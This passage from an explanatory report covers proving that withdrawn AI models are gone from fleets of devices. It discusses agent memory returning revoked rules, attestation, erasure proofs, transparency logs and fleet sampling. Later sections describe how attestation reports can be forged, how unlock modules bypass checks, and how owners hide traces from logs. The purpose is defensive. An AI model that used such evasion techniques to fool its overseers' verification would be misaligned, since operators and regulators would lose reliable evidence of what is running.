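*Revoked but Still Authoritative*, the study that found agents acting on such entries, tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. The researchers wrote nine scenarios, most of which paired an old rule that allowed something harmful with a new rule that forbade it. In one, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release. An agent queried the memory with an ordinary question, read the result and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each of nine models.

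The study's main unsafe-action rates come from two of the systems, Graphiti and mem0. Graphiti returned revoked entries by default, and the researchers switched off the filter that normally hides them in mem0. Both listed the old rule above the new one in every scenario. Across the two systems, the models chose the unsafe action in 43 per cent of trials. The rate ranged from 15 per cent for Grok-4-Fast to 60 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

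The researchers then compared several defences, each over 1,620 trials.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Tell the model to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Check the model's chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Remove revoked entries before the model reads them | 0% |

Telling the model to disregard outdated facts helped little because it couldn't identify which facts were outdated. The check on chosen actions worked better, but the researchers gave it the text of the revoked rules, which is an unrealistic advantage.

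An application can filter out a revoked entry only if the entry has been marked as revoked. When the researchers supplied the new rule as ordinary text and left each system to detect the change, mem0, langmem and cognee recorded a revocation in none of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded one in four scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep doesn't pass the mark on to the application, so the application can't use it to filter.

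The researchers also built a guard that finds contradictory entries and withholds the older one. It stopped some unsafe actions that the filter missed, but it sometimes withheld rules that were still in force. For the glove order, the hospital would do better to mark the bad rule directly, then search the memory as the new agent would to confirm that the search no longer returns the rule.

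## Proving that devices no longer run the withdrawn version

The hospital can search its agent's memory to see whether the bad rule is gone, but the carmaker can't physically inspect 40,000 cars for version 4.2 of its sign reader, so it depends on remote evidence. Suppose it has reissued the 4.1 model as version 4.3, and a regulator asks how the carmaker knows that no car is still running 4.2.

### Five grades of evidence

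The table runs from the weakest evidence about a single car to the strongest.

| Evidence | What the carmaker has | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command accepted | A reply from its own update service | The service took the order | Whether any car received it |
| Update downloaded | A message that the 4.3 files have arrived | The replacement is on the car's disk | Which version is in memory |
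| Version reported by software | A message giving the version as 4.3 | What the reporting program read, often from a settings file | Mistakes or lies by that program |
| Hardware-backed attestation | Hashes of the loaded files, signed by a protected chip | What the car loaded, if the chip and the measuring code are sound | Anything the car did not measure |
| Independent inspection | An outside technician's examination of the car | What that car was running, and how it read test signs | Every other car, and the same car next week |

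Inspection provides the strongest evidence but covers the fewest cars. The carmaker can collect 40,000 accepted commands in a minute, whereas a team of technicians might examine a few hundred cars in a month. It therefore makes sense to seek attestation from every car and inspect a random sample to check the attestations.

### What "Accepted" means

Advantech, which makes industrial computers, offers a service for sending AI models to fleets of devices. One of its commands deletes a model from every device that received it. Advantech's *Delete Model File from All Deployed Devices* lists "Accepted" as the only successful reply.

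The service replies to a deletion request before any device has deleted anything. According to Advantech's *Upload and Deploy an AI Model*, the service queues each deletion until it can reach the device. The operator would get the same reply whether all the devices were online or all were switched off.

The service also keeps a status for each device, which is better evidence. "DELETED" means that the file is gone from the device, but the program using the model may still have it in memory.

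The statuses for installing a replacement also need careful reading. A device passes through "VALIDATED" without checking anything if the operator didn't ask it to check the file's hash. "DEPLOYED" means the new file is in its active location. If the program that uses the file then fails to restart, the service logs a warning but leaves the status unchanged, so a device marked "DEPLOYED" may be running the old model or none at all. The service has no health check to run afterwards.

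Sending a replacement with a different version number doesn't remove the old version from the device, so the operator has to order the deletion separately. Deleting the model from Advantech's cloud leaves the devices' copies in place. It also frees the model's name and version number for reuse. Someone could upload a different file as "4.2" the same day, so the operator should record the withdrawn file's hash.

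"Accepted" is a standard reply meaning that a server has accepted a request to process later. In NVIDIA's *Delete All ModelDeployment Versions*, it means that the service has marked a deployment for deletion. The status changes to "DELETED" once the service has removed the infrastructure that ran the model. Repeating the command after that permanently removes the database entry, so an operator who sends it twice to make sure may erase the record that the deletion worked.

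### Attestation, step by step

Attestation relies on a signature from a part of the car that the ordinary software can't control, rather than on that software's own report. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties involved. For the sign reader, the process would go as follows.

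1. **The car measures its software as it starts.** Code in read-only memory hashes the start-up program before running it. That program hashes the operating system, which in turn hashes the sign reader and its model. A protected chip records each hash.
2. **The carmaker sends a challenge.** Its server, the *Verifier*, sends the car, the *Attester*, a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce.
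3. **The chip signs.** It puts the nonce and the recorded hashes into one message and signs it with a private key that the car's other software cannot read.
4. **The Verifier checks the signature and the nonce.** A certificate from the chip's manufacturer, the *Endorser*, shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed after the challenge, so nobody has replayed last month's message.
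5. **The Verifier compares the hashes with approved values.** The carmaker's release team supplies these as the *Reference Value Provider*. The hash of 4.3 is on its list and the hash of 4.2 is not.
6. **Someone acts on the result.** This is the *Relying Party*, which could be the team counting revoked cars or the server that renews their leases.

By default, the Relying Party does not treat a device as compliant, so a car that sends nothing is not counted as revoked, however likely it is to have updated.

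The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be old. If a driver switched the car on at 8:00 and the challenge arrived at 14:00, the chip would sign hashes that were six hours old. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that old values still hold. They also note that a device's state can change immediately after it signs. The carmaker has to decide how old a result it will accept, and it can shorten the gap between measurement and signing by having the car measure a model every time it loads one.

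A car contains many computers, and not all of them can contact the server. Birkholz and colleagues allow one unit to collect evidence from the others and pass it on. This helps only if the unit running the sign reader can produce evidence. A signed report from the unit that handles the mobile connection is not evidence about a model running on another unit.

#### Making the evidence do some work

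Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that, to stop customers copying its model, ships it encrypted and releases the key only to devices that pass attestation. This method also suits revocation. If each car had to fetch the key whenever it started, the carmaker could refuse the key for version 4.2. But cars that started without a signal would also lose the sign reader, as they would with a very short lease.

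Another of their examples is malware that stops a device from restarting, so that updates never take effect. A timer in protected hardware restarts the device unless the timer regularly receives fresh proof that the device is healthy. The carmaker could use such a timer for cars that have downloaded 4.3 but keep running 4.2, provided they restart only when parked.

The evidence can also help an attacker, because it shows which devices are running weak software. The carmaker should give the regulator the number of cars still on version 4.2 and keep the list of individual cars confidential.

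### What a car has to measure

A hash of the program that runs the sign reader is not enough, since the same program can load 4.2 or 4.3. For an AI system, the measurements have to include everything that shapes the answers:

- the weights;
- any adapter;
- the prompt;
- the settings, such as which filters are on.

In the hospital's letter-writing model, for example, the weights might be correct while an adapter trained on one department's letters still doubles the infant dose. Or the weights and adapter might both be correct, but with an old prompt restored that lacks the line about infants. A hash of the weights alone would match the approved value in either case.

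The program should hash the data while copying it into memory. If the program hashes the file on disk and then reopens it for loading, another program could swap the file in between.

Security chips usually keep these hashes in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. If *m* is the hash of the next item and ‖ means joining two values end to end, the chip computes

new register = hash(old register ‖ *m*).

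The register's final value depends on all the items and their order. The car sends the list of hashes with the signed register, and the Verifier repeats the calculation to check that the list is complete and unaltered.

Suppose a car loads 4.2 at 8:00 and switches to 4.3 at 14:00 without restarting. The register now reflects both, and no program can remove 4.2 from it. The Verifier can tell that 4.3 came second, but not whether the program then released 4.2 from memory or kept using it for some pictures. If the carmaker requires a restart, the old program ends and the register starts again from zero. The new list should then contain only 4.3, which is better evidence that the car has stopped using 4.2.

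Measuring more items makes the list of approved values longer. Three approved sets of weights, four adapters and ten prompts give 120 permitted combinations. An operator that combines the three hashes into one value has to list all 120, but one that records them separately needs only 17 entries. If a prompt contains the date or the user's name, its hash changes whenever those details do. The operator can avoid this by measuring only the fixed template.

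### What processors and GPUs attest today

Current hardware mostly attests the machine and the way it started, not the model it loads afterwards.

According to the chipmaker AMD, one of its server processors measures a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others, while it is being set up. The processor hashes each page of the virtual machine's initial memory into a running value called the launch digest, using much the same formula as above. Because the digest covers only this initial memory, it doesn't include a model that the virtual machine downloads later.

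The component that signs the measurements also varies. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, its machines with an older AMD feature called SEV use the processor only to encrypt memory. The virtual machine's firmware takes the measurements, and a virtual security chip stores and signs them. An outsider who wants evidence independent of the cloud company should therefore ask which component holds the signing key.

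A virtual security chip has a set of numbered registers. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* explains that registers 0 to 7 have roughly standardised uses, and that operating systems and platforms decide how to use the higher ones. An operator could add the hashes of its weights and prompt to a higher register, but it would have to write or install software to do this. Amazon's cloud has a similar chip, whose first two registers always contain constant values so that AWS can safely update the earliest start-up code. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* makes clear that a match in those two registers can't show which version of that code ran.

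Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own attestation. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes this attestation as a check of the GPU's driver, the GPU itself, or both. A genuine GPU with an official driver passes the check whether it is running version 4.2 or 4.3 of the AI software.

The same page describes a fault that can make GPU attestation fail with a mismatched measurement. To fix it, the operator has to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again, because restarting from inside the machine doesn't work. A failed attestation therefore doesn't prove that the device is running a withdrawn model. The operator should count the device as unknown until someone has found the cause.

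An operator has two ways to link a machine's start-up measurement to the model it runs. One is to install a small loading program whose hash is part of the start-up measurement, and have it measure every model before loading it. A Linux feature that logs the hashes of files as programs open them can do part of this. The other is to put the model on a read-only disk whose hash is in the start-up measurement. This is simpler to check, but the operator has to restart the machine to change the model.

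ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, wants cloud providers to let customers attest every component their security depends on. It also advises customers to adopt this kind of protection only when the expected benefit exceeds the development cost. An operator might reasonably settle for software reports and a few inspections for a speed-limit display that a driver can ignore. Attesting the model seems worth the extra work when it runs in a driverless car or an insulin pump.

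### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

The carmaker can show that a car has loaded 4.3 by producing one matching hash. To show that the car is not running 4.2, the carmaker has to account for everything the car is running, because 4.2 could be in a part that nobody measured.

The carmaker should require every loaded item to be on its list of approved values, because searching the measurements only for the hash of 4.2 would miss any altered or converted copy. A renamed or altered copy of 4.2 fails this check because it isn't on the list, so the carmaker doesn't have to predict what the copy looks like.

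Checking a device's software against a list of approved values works for a car whose maker decides what it may run, but works badly on a personal computer, where the owner legitimately installs hundreds of programs that no such list will cover. A developer who wants to show that a laptop no longer runs a withdrawn model can attest the official application, but the owner may be running the same weights in another program.

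Attestation of loaded software also doesn't cover files that are only stored. A copy of version 4.2 on the car's disk does no harm until it is loaded, but a repair script might load it next month.

### Proofs of secure erasure

An operator can sometimes prove that a device has no room for the old software. Perito and Tsudik proposed a way to do this for small embedded devices in 2010. The operator sends the device enough random data to fill all its writable memory, waits until all the data has arrived, and then asks for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it had no room to store anything else.

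A sensor with 64 kilobytes of memory that kept a withdrawn 40-kilobyte program would have room for only 24 kilobytes of the random data and could not return the other 40. Following Perito and Tsudik, *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) gives the exact condition: at some moment in every successful run, the device must hold the same data as the operator, in an amount as large as the device's writable memory.

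The sensor can receive 64 kilobytes over a radio link of 250 kilobits per second in about two seconds. A car's computer with 256 gigabytes of storage would need more than 11 hours to receive enough data to fill it at 50 megabits per second, and as long again to send the data back at the same speed. For 40,000 cars, the carmaker would have to send about 10 million gigabytes and receive the same amount back. Filling the storage also wipes the maps and the operating system, so the carmaker would have to reinstall everything.

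Later methods send less data and make the device do more calculation, but they have drawbacks too. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several. DFKP erases the whole memory and has a formal security proof, but its running time grows faster with memory size than the others', so it may be practical only on devices with little memory. KK is faster but erases only a small fraction of the memory.

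A device can also cheat by having another machine, such as a nearby laptop, store the random data and supply it when asked, so that the device can keep the old program. Most designs therefore assume that the device can communicate only with the operator during the test. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) showed that this assumption isn't necessary by designing three protocols and proving them secure even when the device has outside help. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, the strength of the guarantee depends on the size of the memory, the number of timed exchanges and how high a chance of a successful attack the operator will tolerate.

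Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only the memory that the operator knows about, at the time of the test. If the device has a removable card, version 4.2 may still be on it, and someone can copy it back an hour later. The method best suits cheap sensors and simple medical controllers, which often lack a protected chip for attestation.

For a large device, the operator can encrypt the storage and later destroy the key, which is only a few dozen bytes long. The old data remain on the disk, but nobody can read them. Apple does this on the servers described below, where a security chip creates new random keys for the data disk at every restart and never saves them. Destroying the key takes almost no time, but the operator has to trust that the chip kept no copy of it and that nobody stored an unencrypted copy of the data elsewhere.

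### Transparency logs

Attestation depends on the list of approved values, so outsiders also need to know what is on that list and when it changed. Otherwise the carmaker could announce that it had revoked version 4.2 but keep approving it for some cars, perhaps because the replacement software had failed on them.

A transparency log makes it hard to hide changes to the record of a revocation. When a carmaker revokes version 4.2 of its AI software, it adds an entry to the log with that version's hash and the revocation date. The log's software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. The log's operator signs and publishes the root, which would change if anyone altered an old entry.

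An outsider can make two checks without reading the whole log.

- **The revocation is in the log.** The log supplies the hashes needed to calculate the root from that one entry. A log of a million entries has about 20 levels of pairs, so 20 hashes are enough.
- **Nobody has rewritten the log.** Another short list of hashes shows that today's log contains all of last week's, in the same order, with new entries only at the end.

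Neither check can reveal a second log. The carmaker might keep two internally consistent logs, showing the regulator one in which it had revoked 4.2 and some cars another in which it had not. To detect this, people who see the log in different places have to compare its signed roots. If the roots differ for logs of the same length, someone has seen a false log. Independent organisations can do this routinely by signing each root they see, and a car can refuse any root that lacks their signatures.

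Absence is again harder to prove than presence. A car can confirm with 20 hashes that the log contains a revocation of 4.2. To confirm that the log contains no revocation of 4.3, the car needs either a full list of revoked versions or an index sorted by hash, in which two neighbouring entries prove that nothing lies between them, where 4.3 would be.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes using such logs for AI systems in general. Each deployment, such as a particular model in a particular hospital, would have a signed certificate with an expiry date, and the issuer could revoke it after a serious incident. Publishing revocations in a log would let regulators, insurers and operators see the same status. The scheme exists only as a design, and it would need a body with the authority to issue certificates. A log entry would show only that the issuer had published a revocation,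 and a machine that never checks the log could keep running the model.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built a large AI service, Private Cloud Compute, in which users' devices consult a transparency log. When a request is too demanding for the model on an iPhone, the phone sends it to one of the service's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design, which combines the log with attestation.

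Apple publishes the hashes of all the code that runs on these servers in an append-only log. Before sending a request, the phone obtains attestations from a group of servers and compares their measurements with the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching release can read it, though servers running unlisted software may still exist.

This arrangement is useful for revocation because the user's own device checks the server's software each time someone uses the service. Apple does not have to persuade the user afterwards that a particular server was running approved software. The carmaker could do something similar for services that its cars use over the network. For instance, its map server could accept speed limits only from cars that had just attested that they were running version 4.3, which would stop 4.2's errors from spreading to other cars.

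Outsiders can examine what is in the log. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of listing it, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download releases and run them on a Mac.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that in June 2026 the company extended the system to Google's cloud, the first time it had run outside Apple's own data centres. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the platform that Google built with Apple for this purpose. To withdraw a faulty release, Apple may now have to replace it in Google's data centres, so evidence that doesn't depend on the data centre's owner is more valuable.

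#### What it does not show

Apple designed the system to protect users' privacy, and for someone who wants proof of a revocation it leaves several gaps.

Listing a release does not show that it is still safe to use. Nobody can remove an entry from the log without detection, so a withdrawn release stays there permanently. A phone that accepted any release in the log would accept the withdrawn one too. An operator that copies this design for revocation needs a further rule, such as an expiry date on each entry or a logged list of revoked releases that the phone must also check.

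The phone checks only the servers it is about to use, so even a million successful checks by phones don't show how many servers the fleet has or what each one is running.

A release that matches the log may not determine every setting. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, Apple's security guide has a topic on settings and downloadable files that manage a server's behaviour between restarts. If a fault came from such a setting, the code could match the log both before and after the repair. Apple says it protects the integrity of model files as well as code, which is more than most of the cloud services described above offer by default.

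The log also doesn't show how the model behaves. The research tools run demonstration models, so researchers can use them to study the software around the model but can't test whether the model in service still gives a dangerous answer. They would have to question the live service to test that.

### How much a sample can prove

Attestation can cover the whole fleet, but someone still has to check that the reports are accurate. Suppose a carmaker has two million cars, about as many as in Tesla's Autopilot recall, and every car reports that the withdrawn version, 4.2, is gone. An inspector examines 300 cars chosen at random and finds 4.2 on none of them.

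If a share *p* of the fleet were still running 4.2, the chance of finding none in *n* random cars would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest share that is reasonably compatible with a clean sample, known as the 95 per cent upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

For a sample of 300 cars, the bound is 0.99 per cent. If more than that share of the fleet were running 4.2, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in 20. The bound is not an estimate of the true share, which may well be zero.

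One per cent of two million is still 20,000 cars. The percentage depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the fleet size, so in a fleet of 40,000, the same 300 inspections could not rule out about 400 cars still running the withdrawn version.

#### Adding the devices that don't respond

Now suppose that 3 per cent of the fleet doesn't respond, so the inspector could choose only from the other 97 per cent. The sample says nothing about the 60,000 silent cars, and the carmaker has to allow for the possibility that all of them are running 4.2. If *u* is the share that doesn't respond, the bound for the whole fleet becomes

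*u* + (1 − *u*) × *p* = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0099 = 0.0396,

or about 4 per cent. On two million devices that is about 80,000.

| Cars inspected, none running 4.2 | Share not responding | Upper bound for the fleet | Cars, out of two million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0% | 0.99% | 19,900 |
| 300 | 3% | 3.96% | 79,300 |
| 3,000 | 3% | 3.10% | 61,900 |
| Every car that responds | 3% | 3.00% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1.98% | 39,700 |

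Inspecting ten times as many cars lowers the bound by less than a percentage point, while finding and reconnecting two-thirds of the silent cars halves it. An operator in this position should fund the tracing of silent devices before more inspections.

Silent cars are more likely than others to have the old version, because a car with no signal can neither report its version nor receive the update. The carmaker therefore assumes that every silent car is running 4.2, but it can use a lower figure if it has separate evidence, such as scrappage records for some of them.

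#### When the arithmetic fails

The formula assumes that every responding car has the same chance of selection. The first 300 cars to answer a challenge are probably the ones that people drive most, and a garage may have just updated the cars that visit it, so neither group is a random sample.

If an inspection detects 4.2 only nine times out of ten, a clean sample of 300 gives a bound of 1.1 per cent instead of 0.99. Finding one car in the sample still running 4.2 raises the bound more, to about 1.6 per cent. It also gives the carmaker a fault in the attestation itself to investigate, because that car attested 4.3 while running 4.2.

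Like a canary group, a random sample can miss a rare kind of device. Suppose 10,000 of the two million cars have an unusual computer on which the update always fails. A sample of 300 has a 22 per cent chance of including none of them. The carmaker should sample each type of hardware separately, which may take several times as many inspections but will show which type has the problem.

### Reporting what is unknown

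The carmaker with 40,000 cars can summarize all this in a short statement. Its records might look like this three weeks after the order.

| Status | Cars | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed:** only approved models loaded | 38,650 | Attestation less than 72 hours old, made after a restart |
| **Still running 4.2** | 150 | Attestation, or the car's own software report |
| **Unknown:** no contact since the order | 700 | None |
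| **Unknown:** software report only | 400 | The car reports 4.3, but its hardware can't attest |
| **Unknown:** attestation failed | 100 | Engineers are looking for the cause |
| **Total on the list** | 40,000 | |

The carmaker can accept a software report that a car is still running 4.2, because if the report is wrong, the carmaker will at worst send an unnecessary update. The carmaker needs more than a software report to confirm that a car no longer runs 4.2.

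A model statement based on these records might read:

> Three weeks after the order, 38,650 of the 40,000 cars on our list have shown by attestation that they restarted and loaded only approved models. Another 150 are still running version 4.2, and we do not know what the other 1,200 are running. If the attestations are correct, between 150 and 1,350 cars are running version 4.2. An outside inspector examined 300 of the confirmed cars, chosen at random, and did not find version 4.2 in any of them. Our list does not include replacement computers that garages have not yet fitted.

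The inspector's result does not rule out errors among the 38,650 confirmed cars. A one per cent error rate would mean that about 380 of them still run the withdrawn version, so a cautious reader would raise the upper limit on such cars from 1,350 to roughly 1,730, or 4.3 per cent of the fleet.

The 38,650 confirmed cars make up 96.6 per cent of the whole list. The carmaker could instead have divided them by the 38,800 cars whose status it knows and announced that the revocation was 99.6 per cent complete, but that figure leaves out the cars whose status is unknown, which may still be running the withdrawn version. Regulators define completion in their own ways, so the carmaker may have to report a different percentage to them, but it can give the three counts alongside it.

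If the 700 silent cars had 72-hour leases, they should all have stopped using the sign reader within three days. The carmaker can note this in its report, along with the tests showing that its cars stop using the software when a lease expires. It should still count the 700 as unknown, because the tests only show how the cars were built and it has no evidence of what these particular cars did. It should be similarly cautious about the 38,650 attestations, since anyone who has broken into the chips could have forged them.

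The count of confirmed cars can also fall without anything going wrong. A car that attested on Monday and then spent two weeks in an airport car park has no attestation from the last 72 hours, so it moves from confirmed to unknown. Someone comparing two reports in a row might conclude that the revocation was failing. The carmaker can prevent this misreading by showing separately how many cars have never confirmed and how many have confirmed but not recently. The cars that have never confirmed are the ones to trace first.

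## Modified devices and false reports

The carmaker confirmed 38,650 cars from their signed reports, but some of those reports may be false. A few drivers may want to keep version 4.2 because it reads some speed limits as higher than they are, so it gives fewer speeding warnings than 4.3. An attacker may also want a car to look repaired when it isn't.

### Who alters devices, and how often

A device may be running software the operator did not install. Its owner may have modified it to keep a feature, or an attacker may have broken into it. The cause may also be innocent, such as a garage fitting an old computer or someone restoring a backup.

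Zimperium (2025), which sells security software, found that users had removed the maker's restrictions on 0.25 per cent of its customers' Android phones and 0.04 per cent of their iPhones. Certo's *2025 Mobile Security Roundup* gives a much higher rate for iPhones, 0.67 per cent of those Certo scanned, down from 1.55 per cent. People often scan a phone because they suspect something is wrong with it, so Certo's figure probably overstates the rate for iPhones in general.

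Owners have more reason to modify a device when they have paid for a feature they can't use. Tesla fits the same computer in every car and uses a software lock to keep Full Self-Driving (FSD) off where regulators haven't approved it, as Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers* explains. Some owners bypass the lock with a module that costs about €500 and plugs into the car's internal network. In October 2026 police in Seoul booked 80 people for this and seized 21 modules, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police book 80 people for illegally activating Tesla’s Full Self-Driving mode*. That is a tiny share of the roughly 182,000 Teslas in South Korea that can't legally use FSD, but it counts only the people one city's police found. Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* (2026) says that over 100,000 owners in China "reportedly" installed such modifications,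 but gives no source.

Attackers usually try to keep a compromised device looking normal, so a count of such devices includes only the ones somebody noticed.

Neglect and repair probably leave far more old software in use than owners' modifications do. ThaiCERT's *Half of Mobile Devices Still Run Outdated Operating Systems, Study Finds* (2025), citing Zimperium's data, reports that half of mobile devices run an outdated system and more than a quarter can't upgrade. Nobody has tampered with most of these phones, but they look the same as phones whose owners refuse to update if the operator sees only a version number. The carmaker should therefore treat an old version as an accident at first and send the update again. A car that a garage altered by mistake will usually install 4.3 and attest. If 4.2 is back a week later, someone is probably reinstalling it.

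### How a report can mislead

| What goes wrong | Defence | What the defence costs |
|---|---|---|
| The car's software reports 4.3 while running 4.2 | A protected chip signs hashes of what the car loads | Older cars lack the chip, so the carmaker must inspect them or count them as unknown |
| A healthy car answers the challenge for a modified one | Each chip has its own key, which the carmaker records against one car | Garages have to register every replacement computer |
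| Someone swaps the model after the car has measured it | The car measures every model as it loads it, and the carmaker sends challenges at unpredictable times | More computing and more mobile data |
| Someone sets the clock back so that an expired permission looks valid | The car rejects any time earlier than the last signed time it received, and fetches a new one after losing power | A car that has lost power can't use the sign reader until it has a signal |
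| Someone blocks updates | The permission to run expires unless the carmaker renews it | Healthy cars without a signal lose the feature too |

A registered key shows which computer signed a report, but not whether that computer is the one reading the road signs. A second computer could be reading them while the original answers the challenges. The carmaker can prevent this by having the dashboard accept speed limits only from the registered computer. However, every part locked to another in this way makes the car harder for an independent garage to repair.

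Unlock modules may get past attestation without changing any software. Hernas (2026), in *Tesla remotely disabled the €6,200 FSD feature I had used for months*, says that his tool modified nothing in his Model Y and only sent a command, which the car already supported, to switch on FSD. His account is an owner's unverified complaint against Tesla. If he is right, such a car could pass an attestation of all its files, because every file is genuine.

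A similar module could undo a revocation that relies on a setting. If the carmaker switches off the speed-limit display but leaves model 4.2 on the disk, the module could switch the display back on. Replacing the model prevents that. The carmaker can also have the car's computers authenticate each other's commands, but then every computer needs a key, and garages need a way to obtain new keys.

Carmakers can detect some of these modifications from a car's logs. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* reports that Tesla monitored its cars' logs for abnormal behaviour. But the suspects in Seoul also traded tips on how to keep the activation from leaving records in their cars. A clean log is therefore weak evidence that a car is unmodified if its owner can edit the log, though a suspicious entry is still useful evidence. Records kept outside the car,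 such as those of its requests to the carmaker's servers, are harder for the owner to change.

### When the person holding the device is the adversary

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the keys that sign its attestations and use them to forge reports. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to *Attestable Audit* (2026). The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack, and said software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

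The chipmakers don't regard this as a fault they need to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because the product isn't meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also keeps to the company's earlier position. Trusted execution environments are meant to protect a customer's data from other software on the machine, including the cloud company's own. That is a reasonable aim in a guarded data centre, but it makes a valid signature much weaker evidence when the machine is in the suspect's own building.

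Several proposals therefore add evidence about who has the machine. *Attestable Audit* recommends that a third party with no stake in the result, such as a cloud company, host any machine whose attestations matter. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), the organisation that runs the machines endorses them, so that an attacker can't pass off a machine at home as one of its own. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) requires a second signed report showing that the machine belongs to a cloud provider's platform, but assumes that nobody tampered with the machine before it reached the provider.

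These proposals would help the hospital check a model that a supplier runs in a data centre, but they don't help with a car in its owner's garage, because the owner has the hardware and may want to keep 4.2.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on one generation of AMD server processors that lets an attacker forge reports for any updated firmware version. A server could then appear to have replaced a withdrawn version while still running it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nothing in the design stops the chip's manufacturer from colluding with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a fake device. This risk is remote for a sign reader, but less so for a government checking which models another country is running.

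*Tesla Hackers Find ‘Unpatchable’ Jailbreak to Unlock Paid Features for Free* (Stumpf, 2023) reports that researchers found a hardware flaw in some Tesla computers that no software update can fix. The researchers said the flaw also let them extract the key that identifies a car to Tesla's network. Anyone with such a key could impersonate that car from another machine. A carmaker might notice one key in use in two places, but not if the original car stayed offline.

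Attestation is still good evidence against accidents and most remote attacks, but the carmaker needs inspections to catch determined owners. Inspections should come with little notice, because some sellers of Tesla unlock modules claim that unplugging one restores the car's original settings, so an owner with a week's warning could remove the module and pass.

### Refusing service to devices that can't attest

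An operator can refuse to serve a device that fails to attest, even without knowing why it failed. The operator can withhold a hosted model's answers, the key that decrypts a model file, or access to its network.

Refusal works best when the component can't run without the operator's server. If the hospital's letter-writing model runs on a supplier's machines, the supplier can reject requests from any computer that fails attestation. If a model needs a fresh key each time it starts, refusing the key stops it at the next restart.

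Version 4.2 of the sign reader runs entirely inside the car, so denying it access to a server doesn't stop it. The carmaker can still keep readings from cars running 4.2 out of its shared map. Denying server access also doesn't stop people from running open-weight models they have already downloaded.

Withholding data can also make a component more dangerous if it keeps running. A driving system that stops receiving map updates may follow outdated lanes through new roadworks. An operator that wants to stop such a system should keep sending map updates but deny it permission to start the next trip.

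In April 2026, Tesla went further than refusing service and remotely disabled FSD on cars in which it had detected unlock modules. According to the warning that Teslarati printed, Tesla had disabled some driver-assistance functions as a precaution, and a later update might restore some of them. Some owners reported permanent bans, although Basenor's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026) cites a social media post saying that Tesla had begun lifting some of them in August. Tesla could disable FSD remotely because the cars were connected and their software still accepted its commands. An owner who had cut the connection first would presumably have kept FSD but lost updates and online services.

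Refusal also affects people who have changed nothing. In the carmaker's records, 500 cars have failed to attest, most of them because they lack the hardware. If owners modify cars as often as Zimperium's customers modify Android phones, about 100 of the 40,000 cars have been altered, and a few of those may be forging valid reports. Cutting off all 500 cars would mainly punish people with older cars, and would miss any that forge valid reports. The carmaker would do better to stop the 500 cars from contributing to the map and offer their owners an inspection.

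### Objections from owners

Hernas asks whether drivers own their cars or only a licence to use them. He says he paid €6,200 plus tax for the FSD package, and that Tesla disabled it remotely and then refused warranty service. Critics of such modifications usually reply that unapproved driving software endangers pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to the risk. That is a good reason to remove it from cars on public roads, but it doesn't justify everything a manufacturer can do with remote access to a car.

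Jalopnik's *Tesla Remotely Removes Autopilot Features From Customer's Used Tesla Without Any Notice* reports that Tesla sold a car to a dealer on 15 November, audited it remotely three days later, and removed two driver-assistance packages with a software update in December. The car's original window sticker listed the features, and their removal had nothing to do with a safety fault. An owner who has read about such cases has a reason to block updates, including safety updates. Manufacturers should therefore handle billing disputes separately from safety orders, and include the hazard, the affected function and a way to appeal in every safety order.

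A safety order should also remove only what is hazardous. Hernas says his car also stopped recognizing stop signs and traffic lights, and that his app still lists the whole package as included. If so, Tesla removed a function that might have prevented a crash, and its records of what the car had were inconsistent.

Approval rules don't always reflect how dangerous the software is, either. South Korea allows FSD on American-built Teslas because a trade agreement exempts them from local safety certification, while Chinese-built ones need that certification and have not passed it. A Korean owner can fairly complain that the law treats similar software differently depending on where the car was made. The police reply that unauthorised FSD may fail to recognise driving conditions properly, which is a reason to test it on those cars before allowing it. Electrek supports Tesla's action against the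 modules but argues that the real remedy is for Tesla to get the feature approved and deliver what people paid for. Where that isn't possible, a refund would at least remove one motive for buying a module.

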